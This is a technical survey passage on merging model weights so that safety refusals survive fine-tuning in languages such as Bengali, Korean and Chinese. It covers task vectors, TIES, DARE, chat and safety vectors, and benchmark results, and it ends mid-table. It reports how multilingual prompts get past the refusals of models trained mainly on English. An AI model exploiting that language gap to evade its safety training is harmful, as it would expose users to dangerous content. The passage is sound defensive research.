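# Merging models and swapping layers to keep safety training in languages other than English

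## Why refusals are lost in other languages, and what merging needs

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. They use mostly English examples, and the refusals carry over only partly to other languages. Suppose a team has a model that refuses well in English and wants it to write good Bengali and still refuse. Training the model further on Bengali text often weakens its refusals. The team could then write safety examples in Bengali and train again, but this takes native speakers and money. Model merging is cheaper. It combines the weights of several models into one without further training, so fluency can come from one model and refusals from another. Merging requires access to the weights, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, mostly with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

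### The parts of a model and the stages of training

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, has about eight billion of them. Most are in a stack of transformer layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, which transforms the information at each position separately. Before the first layer, an embedding matrix turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers. After the last layer, an output head turns the final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

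Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a large amount of text, and continued pretraining extends this training with raw text in the target language. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. Models usually learn refusals during SFT or DPO, when the developer supplies harmful prompts with answers that decline or marks the refusal as the better of two answers.

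The base model is the shared starting point for the models that a team merges, and it may already be a chat model that follows instructions. A language expert is a copy of the base model trained further in one target language. A safety expert is a copy trained further to refuse harmful requests, usually on English data.

### How wide the gap is

The usual benchmark is MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts from *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It began with 315 English prompts, 15 from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from a dataset that Anthropic collected by having people attack its models. Native speakers translated all of them into nine languages: Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. A second group of native speakers checked a random sample of the translations, with a target pass rate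 above 97%.

Each answer is labeled safe, unsafe, or invalid, where invalid means incoherent or beside the point. The unsafe rate is the share of unsafe answers among all answers, including invalid ones, so a model with very poor Swahili can score well by producing nonsense. Of the three open models that Deng and colleagues tried, Llama 2 Chat had the lowest unsafe rate and also far more invalid answers than the other two. In 2023, the commercial model GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to 0.63% of the English prompts and 28.25% of the Bengali ones.

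Open models show a wider gap. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) tested the chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MultiJail. Its unsafe rate was 10.2% in English and averaged 46.0% across Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. After they fine-tuned a language expert for each of the four on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instruction examples, the average rose to 53.9%.

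That eight-point rise varies widely by language. Korean rose from 37.8% to 57.9% and Bengali from 42.8% to 50.0%, while Swahili and Telugu each changed by less than three points. The Korean expert's learning rate was at least six times that of the others, which may partly explain its larger rise. But Korean also rose most on a second model, Qwen3 8B, where its learning rate was the same as for Bengali and Telugu. The figures also depend on the judge model, the language model that labels the answers. With a second judge, the Llama average showed a smaller rise, from 32.6% before language tuning to 37.8% after. Shin and Hwang used GPT-4o to translate the Korean and Telugu prompts, so those prompts lack the native-speaker check that the original set had.

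### Two explanations

One explanation is that the safety data is in English. Deng and colleagues argue that a model learns its many languages from multilingual text in pretraining, but the later safety stage does not regulate those languages properly. The other explanation is that training on new data overwrites weights that earlier behaviour depended on, and nothing in an ordinary Bengali dataset rewards the model for keeping its refusals. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat the loss of safety after fine-tuning as "catastrophic forgetting", including when the new data is harmless. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, cites experiments by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which harmless data in new or synthetic languages degraded safety.

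In the Llama figures, the gap that exists before any language tuning is much larger than the loss from tuning. English and the other four languages start about 36 points apart, and tuning adds eight. A merge that only undid the forgetting would still leave an unsafe rate of about 46%, which is too high for a released model. This is why there is interest in a separate safety expert, whose training goes beyond what the base model had.

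Language tuning weakens refusals only in some models and languages. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, wrote 1,000 harmless English prompts and answers with the help of a language model, translated them into eight other languages, and fine-tuned six small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on each of the nine versions. After tuning on Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B-IT complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct complied more often in English whatever the tuning language, but compliance in the tuning language itself rose for only four of the nine. Qwen3-0.6B mostly became less compliant, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so it may simply have deteriorated. A team should therefore check whether its own tuned model refuses less often before trying to repair it.

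An English safety expert could contribute little in Swahili if the model did not internally distinguish harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested for this distinction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct across 23 languages. Refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in languages with plentiful web text to 43.9% in those with the least, including Swahili. To find a direction that marks harmfulness, they took the average internal activations for harmful prompts in the well-resourced languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones. This direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the poorly resourced languages, but the scores were lower, often too low to trigger a refusal. Adding more of the direction while the model ran restored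 many refusals. Because they edited activations, not weights, this is indirect evidence for merging, but it makes a transfer from English plausible.

### Adding and subtracting weights

The central object in merging is the task vector, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined as the weights of a trained model minus the weights of its base model, number by number:

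τ = θ_trained − θ_base

Here θ stands for the full list of a model's weights. To apply the vector to another model with weights θ, one adds it, multiplied by a scaling factor λ:

θ_new = θ + λτ

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the safety expert and 0.48 in the Bengali expert, safety training changed it by +0.03. With λ = 1, merging adds that change to the Bengali expert's weight, giving 0.48 + 0.03 = 0.51, and does the same for the other eight billion weights. The full set of differences is called a safety vector when it is meant to isolate safety training. A chat vector is the difference between a released chat model and its pretrained base, so it carries both instruction following and safety.

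Subtracting a task vector can also reduce an unwanted behavior. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic internet comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

A neural network is far from a linear function of its weights, and averaging two networks that started from different random weights generally does not work. Song and Zheng (2026) explain why in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Reordering the units inside a layer and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match produces a network that computes exactly the same thing. Two independently trained networks have unrelated orderings, so averaging them mixes unrelated features. Merging can work for two fine-tuned copies of one base model because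 they keep the ordering they inherited. Fine-tuning also moves the weights only a little, and both copies tend to stay in the same "basin", a connected region of weight settings where the loss (the training error) is low.

How far apart the two models are then matters in a way one can write down. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models and θ_avg is their plain average, then

loss(θ_avg) − ½ [loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)] ≤ (K/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

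where K limits how sharply the loss can curve and the double bars measure distance. Doubling the distance makes the possible damage four times as large. The comparison, though, is with the *mean* of the two parents. On harmful Bengali prompts the language expert may be a bad parent, and the inequality then gives no assurance that the merged model refuses as well as the safety expert.

Merging needs more than small distances, because two small changes can still cancel. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors from different image-classification tasks were close to orthogonal (they point in nearly unrelated directions), and suggested that this is why they interfere so little when added. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves, for a simplified setting of two-way classification, that addition works when the tasks are unrelated or aligned. A Swahili dataset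 in which every prompt gets a helpful answer also trains compliance to some extent, so its task vector partly opposes the one for refusing harmful requests, even though writing Swahili and refusing seem unrelated.

### What to check before a merge

Both models need the same architecture, with the same number of layers and weight matrices of the same shapes. Otherwise, some weights in one model would have no matching weights in the other to be added to.

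The models need the same ancestor as well as equal shapes, and the ancestor's exact version matters. If a Bengali model descends from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its task vector is its weights minus those of the Instruct model. Subtracting the plain pretrained Llama 3.1 8B instead gives a vector that mixes the Bengali training with all of Meta's chat training, and adding that vector to another chat model would apply the chat training twice.

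The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, also has to match, because each row of the embedding matrix belongs to one token. Teams that adapt a model to a language with its own script often break this condition by adding several thousand tokens, which enlarges the embedding matrix and output head. They do this because tokenizers built mainly for English split such text into tiny fragments. For Amharic, the standard Qwen2.5 vocabulary needs about 3.5 times as many generation steps as an extended one.

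Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) give a procedure for this case in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*. They merge only the transformer layers and keep the language model's enlarged embedding matrix and output head. Then they copy the weights for the special tokens that mark the start and end of each user or assistant turn from the original chat model. Without this copying, their merged Llama 3.1 8B models lost 8 points on an English instruction-following test and 21 points on an English school mathematics test.

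Finally, neither model should have drifted far from the base. Ilharco and colleagues found that high learning rates hurt the sum of two task vectors more than they hurt either fine-tuned model alone, so a language expert can perform well alone and still merge badly. A simple measure of drift is the size of the task vector divided by the size of the base weights in each layer, though there is no accepted cutoff. *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that adding a chat vector to a Llama 2 13B model still worked after continued pretraining on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. Training only some layers can also confine the drift. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained only the embeddings, the output head, and the top two and bottom two layers, so all the layers in between stayed identical to the original.

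### Which operation fits which ingredients

| What the team has | What to do |
|---|---|
| A released chat model, its pretrained base, and a copy of that base adapted to the target language | Add the chat vector: adapted base + (chat model − pretrained base) |
| A good base model, and the data and computing power to train two experts | Train a language expert and a safety expert from that base, then blend all their weights or swap layers between them |
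| Only a finished language model with weakened refusals | Find its ancestor, train a safety expert from it, and add the safety vector: language model + λ (safety expert − ancestor) |

The chat vector needs no instruction data in the target language, but it needs the pretrained base model, and some developers release only the chat version, as Microsoft did with Phi-4 for safety reasons. Yamaguchi and colleagues work around this by continuing to pretrain the chat model itself on the target language and then blending the result with the original chat model.

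Training two experts gives the most control, because the team can start both from the same checkpoint and keep the learning rates low. The safety expert needs relatively little data. Shin and Hwang trained theirs on about 2,000 English examples. But a team that has both datasets could instead train a single model on them together (data mixing), so merging has to work better than that to be worthwhile.

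A team starting with a finished language model first needs to identify the model it was trained from. If no documentation names this ancestor, or its weights are no longer available, the team cannot subtract them from the language model's weights. If the ancestor is a chat model that refuses well, the team can skip the safety expert and blend the language model directly with the ancestor. This is quicker, but it draws only on the ancestor's own refusals, which may have been weak in the target language from the start. *BYOL* (2026), a study of adapting models to low-resource languages, found that merging helped preserve English-aligned behaviour on bias and toxicity, but judged that merging alone was unlikely to guarantee robust safety across languages.

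## Ways to blend all the weights of two models

Suppose a team has trained a safety expert and a Bengali expert from the same base model and wants to merge them. Researchers in this field use five rules: task arithmetic, linear averaging, spherical interpolation (SLERP), TIES and DARE. The rules matter most where the two experts changed the same weight in opposite directions.

An example with four weights shows how the methods differ. Suppose safety training changed the weights by τ_s = (0.4, −0.1, 0.0, 0.2) and language training changed them by τ_l = (−0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1). Real changes are far smaller, but only the proportions matter here. The two kinds of training moved the first two weights in opposite directions. The first weight is the most important to follow because safety training changed it the most.

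### Task arithmetic and linear averaging

Task arithmetic adds both task vectors to the base model, each multiplied by a coefficient:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ_s τ_s + λ_l τ_l

With both coefficients at 1, the base weights change by (−0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The first weight moves in the direction of the language training. The fourth moves further than in either expert, because training raised it in both. Ilharco and colleagues mostly used a single coefficient for the whole sum. They used two in one experiment on classifying the sentiment of reviews, because giving one vector a larger coefficient raised accuracy.

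Linear averaging mixes the experts' full weights in shares that add up to 1:

θ_merged = α θ_s + (1 − α) θ_l

Each expert is the base plus its task vector, so this equals θ_base + α τ_s + (1 − α) τ_l. Linear averaging is therefore task arithmetic with coefficients that sum to 1, and the team can do it without a copy of the base model. Taking half of each expert gives (−0.1, 0.1, 0.25, 0.15). The conflict on the first weight is resolved the same way as before, but now the changes the experts agree on shrink too. The fourth weight rises by 0.15, less than the safety expert's 0.2.

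This dilution can lower accuracy. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) merged T5 language models they had fine-tuned on separate tasks such as question answering. When they merged two tasks, simple averaging lost about 10% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while task arithmetic lost almost nothing. These models are much smaller than today's chat models, and the tasks did not include refusals.

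### SLERP

SLERP treats each model's weights as an arrow from the origin and moves along the arc between the two arrows, where linear averaging takes the straight line. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, give the formula as

θ_merged = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ₂

where Ω is the angle between the arrows and t runs from 0 (only the first model) to 1 (only the second). The point of the arc is to preserve length, since the plain average of two arrows that point in different directions is shorter than the arrows themselves.

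The choice between SLERP and linear averaging should matter little for two fine-tuned copies of one base model, because most of their weights are nearly equal and the angle between them is small. At 5 degrees, a halfway SLERP multiplies each model by 0.5005, while linear averaging multiplies it by 0.5. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) reports a test consistent with this. It merged Llama 2 7B Chat with Meditron-7B, a version of Llama 2 7B with continued pretraining on medical text, and the linear and SLERP merges scored within half a point of each other on all six benchmarks.

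A team can also apply SLERP to the task vectors, and the angle between them is large, about 130 degrees in the four-weight example. The halfway formula then multiplies each vector by 1.19 and gives (−0.24, 0.24, 0.60, 0.36), a larger change than plain addition gives. Two merges that are both called SLERP can therefore be very different.

### TIES

Yadav and colleagues designed TIES to deal with two problems in adding task vectors. Fine-tuning makes many small changes that contribute little but dilute the important ones, and changes with opposite signs cancel. Their method works on the task vectors in three steps:

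1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the k% of values with the largest magnitude and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the trimmed values and take the sign of the sum.
3. Average: for each weight, take the mean of the nonzero values that have the elected sign, and ignore the others.

The result, multiplied by a coefficient λ, goes onto the base model.

If we keep the top half in the example, the safety update becomes (0.4, 0, 0, 0.2) and the language update (−0.6, 0, 0.5, 0). The sum on the first weight is −0.2, which is negative, so TIES discards the positive safety value and uses the language value in full. The final change is (−0.6, 0, 0.5, 0.2). Addition gave a compromise of −0.2 on the first weight, but TIES removes the largest safety change entirely because the language update there is larger. It keeps the safety change of 0.2 on the fourth weight in full.

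Merging can noticeably hurt performance when a large weight change loses the sign election. Yadav and colleagues took models with a small set of fine-tuned weights and reversed the signs of the largest 20% or 30% of the changes, with increasing probability. Performance fell steadily, whereas reversing the remaining 70% or 80% had little effect. Magnitude is evidently a crude way to choose the sign. When the team instead took the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks together, the merged model's average score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1.

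In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) merged two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B, WizardLM for following instructions and WizardMath for mathematics. WizardMath alone solved 64.2% of a set of school mathematics problems. The task-arithmetic merge solved 66.3%, but the TIES merge solved only 15.8%, although it still followed instructions well. Yu and colleagues suspect that the trimming step in TIES caused the drop. WizardMath may also have lost too many of the sign elections, and a safety expert could lose its refusals in the same way.

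TIES was also built for merging many models. In Yadav and colleagues' tests, it performed about as well as task arithmetic with two tasks, and its lead grew with the number of tasks.

Aakanksha and colleagues' multilingual study gives a different formula for TIES. It uses the models' raw weights, picks the sign that most of the models share regardless of magnitude, and averages the absolute values of all the models' weights. Taken literally, this would miss most conflicts. In the earlier example, a weight goes from 0.50 to 0.53 in one expert and to 0.48 in the other. The changes have opposite signs, but both raw weights are positive, so the formula would detect no conflict. Aakanksha and colleagues ran their merges with the software library mergekit, whose TIES works on task vectors, so the formula is probably a loose description of what they did.

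### DARE

DARE, which Yu and colleagues introduced, stands for "drop and rescale". It sets each change δ in a task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the surviving changes by 1/(1 − p). The expected value stays the same:

p · 0 + (1 − p) · δ/(1 − p) = δ

Each output of a layer is a sum over thousands of weights, so the random errors partly cancel. Yu and colleagues dropped 90% of the changes from supervised fine-tuning with little loss, and 99% in a 70-billion-parameter model. If both updates lose 90% of their changes, only 1% of the weights keep changes from both, so the updates rarely conflict directly. DARE only prepares the task vectors, and the team still has to combine them by addition or by TIES (DARE followed by TIES is known as DARE-TIES).

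In one random draw on the four weights with p = 0.5, the safety update might keep its first two values and the language update its last two. Doubling the kept values gives (0.8, −0.2, 0, 0) for safety and (0, 0, 1.0, 0.2) for language, which add up to (0.8, −0.2, 1.0, 0.2). This draw keeps the large safety change to the first weight, but another could drop it and keep the language change, which would change that weight by −1.2. The four equally likely outcomes for that weight are −0.4, 0.8, −1.2 and 0. They average −0.2, the same as under plain addition, so DARE does not favor the smaller update on average.

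DARE also adds noise. The variance of a rescaled change is δ²p/(1 − p), so large changes bring much more noise than small ones. Yu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning usually moves a weight by less than 0.002, while continued pretraining can move it by about 0.03. They tested DARE on WizardCoder-Python-13B, using its changes from Llama 2 13B, which included the effects of training on 500 billion tokens, mostly code. Dropping just 10% of the changes cut the model's score on a programming test from 63.4% to zero.

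A language expert made by continued pretraining may be in the same position, though few teams train on anything like 500 billion tokens. Goddard and colleagues' medical merge is a useful comparison, because Meditron also went through continued pretraining. DARE-TIES came last of the four rules on all six benchmarks, two of which are shown here:

| Model | Medical exam questions (MedMCQA) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
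|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 35.5 | 46.4 |
| Meditron-7B | 24.1 | 33.1 |
| Linear average | 36.7 | 48.4 |
| SLERP | 36.9 | 48.0 |
| TIES | 32.3 | 45.0 |
| DARE-TIES | 27.6 | 41.2 |

None of the six benchmarks measured refusals. Still, a team with a heavily trained language expert model should probably start with the simple merging rules. If the team wants to use DARE, it should probably apply it only to the safety update.

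### Compare the sizes of the updates first

In the example, the language update overrides the safety update for the first weight because it is larger. Real pairs of experts can be just as unequal. Shin and Hwang, for instance, used roughly 35 to 40 times as many examples for each language expert as for the safety expert. The learning rate also affects the size of an update, so it is better to measure the size than to infer it from the number of examples.

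The usual measure of an update's size is its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the example, the norm is 0.46 for the safety update and 0.84 for the language update, so the language update is about 1.8 times as large. Coefficients of 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for language make the two roughly equal, and task arithmetic then gives (0.06, 0.06, 0.25, 0.23). The first weight now moves slightly in the safety direction.

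In TIES, the safety update has to be scaled before the sign election. Doubling it first turns the result into (0.8, 0, 0.5, 0.4), and the safety change wins. The λ in Yadav and colleagues' formula scales both updates equally after the election, so it cannot reverse the outcome.

Equal norms are only a starting point, because a small update can have a large effect on behavior. The ratio of norms can also vary from layer to layer, so it is worth computing for each one. Scaling up the update from a short safety run may work, since Ilharco and colleagues found in image models that a task vector settles into its final direction early in training and that its usefulness levels off after a few hundred steps. But a safety coefficient well above 1 moves the weights further than the safety expert's training did, which risks over-refusal.

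Sometimes no pair of coefficients works. If continued pretraining moved the weights fifteen times as far as safety training did (0.03 against 0.002), equalizing the norms requires either multiplying the safety update by fifteen or discarding most of the language training. In that case, retraining one of the experts makes more sense than searching for a better merging rule.

### Choosing the settings

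| Rule | What to set | Values that researchers used |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | A coefficient for each update | 0.4 as a default (Yadav and colleagues); 0.5 or 1.0 (Yu and colleagues) |
| Linear averaging | The share of each model | Half each, or a range of shares |
| SLERP | The blend ratio t, fixed or varying with depth | 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 (Aakanksha and colleagues) |
| TIES | The density (share of changes kept) and a coefficient | 20% and 1 as defaults (Yadav and colleagues); 50%, 70% or 90% (Yu and colleagues) |
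| DARE | The drop rate p | 0.1 to 0.99 on single models (Yu and colleagues) |

The best coefficient can depend on the language. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) tests a method called Safety Arithmetic for comparison, with a coefficient of 0.5 for Chinese, Russian and Thai models and 0.3 for German and Japanese ones. These values were chosen so that the models could still generate text properly.

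Settings can also vary with depth. In an example from Aakanksha and colleagues, a blend ratio of [0, 0.5, 1] means that the first layer comes entirely from Model 2, the middle layers are an even mix, and the last layer comes entirely from Model 1, with the ratio changing gradually in between. This is easy to confuse with the same study's SLERP formula, where 0 means only Model 1. The study used depth-varying ratios for SLERP, TIES and DARE-TIES but not for linear averaging, so any difference in safety between its SLERP and linear merges may come from the depth schedule rather than SLERP's arc.

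To find good settings, teams usually make many merges and score each one on held-out data. Most of the compute goes to scoring, and five possible values at each of three depths give 125 candidates. The held-out set should contain harmful and harmless prompts in the target language, because English prompts alone would select the settings with the best English refusals. It should also include some ordinary tasks. Judging merges only by their unsafe rate would tend to select the largest safety coefficient, since more weight on the safety expert reduces both harmful answers and general ability, as Aakanksha and colleagues found.

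Most teams run their merges with Arcee's *mergekit*, a free library that implements all five rules and about a dozen others. The user writes a short configuration file. This one performs task arithmetic with the coefficients from the example:

```yaml
merge_method: task_arithmetic
base_model: path/to/base-model
models:
  - model: path/to/safety-expert
    parameters:
      weight: 0.9
  - model: path/to/bengali-expert
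    parameters:
      weight: 0.5
dtype: bfloat16
```

The library loads only the weight matrices it needs at the moment, so it runs on an ordinary processor or on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Users can vary the merging weight by layer depth by giving a list of numbers instead of one, and can use name filters to give attention and MLP parts different values. For TIES, they can set the density and weight of each model separately, as a tutorial for IBM's *MergeKit wrapper* shows.

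Two of the library's options are worth checking: "normalize" and the tokenizer setting. In the code for linear averaging, which NVIDIA reproduces, "normalize" divides the weighted sum by the total of the weights, so weights of 1 and 1 mean half of each model. The same division would turn task arithmetic from addition into averaging. The tokenizer setting is for models with different vocabularies. If only the Bengali expert has a token, mergekit copies its embedding into the other model before merging. If both models have the token, mergekit blends the two embeddings, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues kept the language model's own.

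### Choosing a rule automatically

Several methods try to replace this trial and error. *SimMerge* (Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier ones. AdaMerge, from 2024, picks the coefficients that make the merged model's predictions most confident on unlabeled data. This is a doubtful goal for safety, since a model can be just as confident when it complies with a harmful request as when it refuses. A 2025 framework by Su and Geiping searches over whole merging recipes, including ones that treat layers differently, and uses evaluations that need less compute to narrow the options. It still has to make and test many merges.

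SimMerge, a method from researchers at the AI company Cohere, predicts which merging rule will work best before any models are merged. It runs both models on a small set of unlabeled prompts and measures how much their predictions and internal activations differ. It also measures the angle and distance between their weights. A small neural network uses these measurements to predict how well a linear, SLERP or TIES merge would score on a given task, and the team performs only the merge with the highest predicted score.

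To train the predictor, Bolton and colleagues made 240 pairs from 7-billion-parameter models specialized in code, mathematics, multilingual tasks or the use of retrieved documents and tools. They merged each pair in all three ways. Linear averaging gave the best result for 96 pairs, SLERP for 88 and TIES for 56, so no method was reliably best. For some pairs, whether linear averaging or SLERP did better may have been close to chance, because the two methods are so similar at small angles.

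Each merge's score is the share of a performance gap that it closed, where 0% is the score of the model without the relevant specialization and 100% is the specialist's. SimMerge closed 65.0% of the gap on average, and the best fixed rule, linear averaging, closed 41.8%. On multilingual tasks SimMerge reached 46.9%, while TIES scored −10.2%, worse than the model without multilingual specialization. The same predictor, without retraining, also beat all three fixed rules on three-way merges of 111-billion-parameter models.

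Bolton and colleagues didn't measure refusals, and a predictor trained on mathematics and code scores gives no information about which merge will refuse a harmful request in Bengali. SimMerge also doesn't show how much weight the safety expert should get, because every merge used equal shares. A company with hundreds of models could train a similar predictor on measured unsafe rates, but with 240 pairs and three rules it would have to test 720 merged models. A team with only two experts would do better to try a few rules and coefficients directly.

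## Adding a safety or chat vector to a model trained on another language

The simplest merge adds one weight difference to a model that already writes the target language. Huang and colleagues began this line of work in 2023 with the chat vector, which transfers a chat model's training to another language. Later researchers have tried to separate safety from the rest of that training, scale the difference, or apply it to only a few weights.

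### The chat vector in Chinese

Meta released Llama 2 as a pretrained base model and as Llama 2 Chat, which it made using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people's judgments of the model's answers guide its training, so repeating it in Chinese would take many new judgments from Chinese speakers. Huang and colleagues instead added Llama 2's chat vector at full strength to the 13-billion-parameter base model after its continued pretraining in Traditional Chinese.

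An alternative to adding a chat vector is to continue pretraining Llama 2 Chat on the Chinese text. Both methods use the same chat training and Chinese text, but in a different order, so comparing them shows whether adding weights has any advantage.

The first comparison measured toxicity. The team used GPT-4 to translate about 2,200 openings of English web texts into Chinese. More than half of the openings came from a set that tends to provoke toxic continuations. Each model continued the texts, and an automatic scorer of offensive language rated each continuation from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

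| Model (Llama 2 13B, 2023) | Mean toxicity score | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, continued on Chinese | 0.16 | 8% |
| Base model, continued on Chinese, then fine-tuned on Chinese instructions | 0.09 | 4% |
| Chat model, continued on Chinese | 0.11 | 4% |
| Chat model, continued on Chinese, then fine-tuned on Chinese instructions | 0.08 | 3% |
| Base model, continued on Chinese, plus chat vector | 0.07 | 1% |

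Adding the chat vector worked better than continuing to train the chat model, with or without the extra fine-tuning. A likely reason is that continued pretraining trains the model only to predict the next word of Chinese text, which can undo some of the chat training. Adding the chat vector afterwards applies the full change from chat training. However, producing toxic text when continuing a web page differs from complying with a harmful request, which the second comparison tested directly.

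Huang and colleagues tested safety with 200 prompts from each of seven scenarios in a Chinese safety benchmark, including insults, crimes, physical harm and privacy. GPT-3.5 labeled the answers. They also checked automatically whether each answer was in Chinese, which affects how to interpret the unsafe rates. The table shows averages across the seven scenarios. Chinese-LLaMA is another team's Chinese adaptation, also with 13 billion parameters.

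| Model | Unsafe rate | Answers in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **Traditional Chinese Llama 2** | | |
| Continued pretraining and fine-tuning | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| Chat model with the same two stages | 7.9% | 99.9% |
| Continued pretraining, plus chat vector | 6.1% | 62.6% |
| Continued pretraining and fine-tuning, plus chat vector | 3.4% | 100% |
| **Chinese-LLaMA** | | |
| Continued pretraining, plus chat vector | 0.7% | 20.9% |
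| Continued pretraining, plus half the chat vector | 16.2% | 99.9% |
| Continued pretraining and fine-tuning | 1.7% | 100% |
| Continued pretraining and fine-tuning, plus chat vector | 0.6% | 48.1% |
| Continued pretraining and fine-tuning, plus half the chat vector | 0.4% | 100% |

The best evidence for the method comes from the first model after fine-tuning. Adding the chat vector cut its unsafe answers from 299 out of 1,400 to 47, and all the answers were in Chinese. Most of the improvement came from the scenarios on insults, where the unsafe rate fell from 66% to 7.5%, and crimes, where it fell from 37.5% to 2.5%.

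The 0.7% for Chinese-LLaMA is much less impressive, because about four in five answers were not in Chinese. They were mostly in English, the language of most of Llama 2 Chat's training. An English refusal is safe, but it is little use to someone who reads only Chinese, and it doesn't show how the model behaves when it answers in Chinese.

Halving the chat vector got the model to answer in the right language but lost much of the safety. Unsafe answers to the insult prompts rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. The model also followed instructions less well, and its score on 80 everyday questions fell from 7.1 to 4.6 out of 10. A model trained only on raw Chinese text gets all of its chat behavior from the vector, and half was too little. Half was enough for the Chinese-LLaMA fine-tuned on Chinese instructions, which gave 24 unsafe answers out of 1,400 without the vector and six with half of it. However,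 that model was already fairly safe, so it had little room to improve.

A team with some instruction data in the target language should therefore fine-tune on it first, then try the vector at several strengths and check that the answers are safe and in the right language. Huang and colleagues used only automatic judges, could not compare their method with RLHF in Chinese, and did not test for over-refusal.

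### Korean, Mistral and English

Huang and colleagues also tried the chat vector on a Korean model and on a different base model, but they did not test safety in either case. They added the Llama 2 chat vector to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that another developer had trained further on Korean text. GPT-4 rated the resulting model's answers to the 80 everyday questions 6.08 out of 10, against 4.15 for a version fine-tuned on Korean instructions, and all the answers were in Korean. So whether adding the vector leads a model to answer in English depends on the model that receives it.

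The second trial used Breeze-7B, a version of Mistral 7B with continued pretraining in Traditional Chinese. Its vocabulary differs in size from Mistral's, so the team left out the embedding matrix and output head when adding half of the chat vector from Mistral's instruction-tuned model. The merged model scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own instruction-tuned version.

In a further test with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, fine-tuning on Chinese instructions lowered the score on the English questions to 1.64. The model with the chat vector scored 7.04, not far below Llama 2 Chat's 7.91. On the Chinese questions, the chat-vector model scored 6.58, slightly higher than the fine-tuned one. The chat vector therefore has a substantial advantage for a team that serves users in both languages.

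### Separating safety from helpfulness

A chat vector contains changes for both instruction following and refusals, because RLHF and DPO usually train for both at once. If a language model already follows instructions in Hindi, adding the whole vector also adds a second set of instruction-following changes, learned mostly in English.

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed a narrower difference. They compared the chat model with a copy that had lost its refusals but was otherwise about as helpful. Subtracting one from the other cancels most of what the two have in common, including the ability to follow instructions, and the remainder is mainly safety:

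δ_safe = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned copy

Their method, RESTA (from "restoring safety through task arithmetic"), adds part of this safety vector to a fine-tuned model. The argument for it starts by splitting what fine-tuning did into a useful change for the new task and an unwanted step away from safety:

θ_tuned = θ_aligned + δ_task − λδ_safe

Adding the safety vector with a coefficient γ then gives

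θ_repaired = θ_aligned + δ_task + (γ − λ)δ_safe

If γ equals λ, the last term disappears, and the model keeps its new skill and refuses as the original chat model did. A larger γ would make it refuse more than the original, possibly to the point of over-refusal. Nobody can observe λ directly, and Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 for every model. The derivation also assumes that fine-tuning damages safety along the same single direction for every dataset and language.

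They tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat, which they fine-tuned on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, on code, and on mathematics. The Chinese and Hindi data came to about 50,000 examples each, mixed with 50,000 English ones. They trained each model twice, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

For the safety test they wrote CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions that covers 11 categories, from malware to child abuse. A language model translated the questions into Chinese and Vietnamese, and a speaker of each language corrected the translations. GPT-4 judged the answers. Having the same questions in three languages makes it possible to see how well the repair carries over. These are the unsafe rates for the model tuned on Chinese with LoRA:

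| Language of the questions | Llama 2 7B Chat | After tuning on Chinese | With the safety vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.2% | 36.0% | 15.0% |
| Vietnamese | 10.2% | 53.4% | 25.3% |
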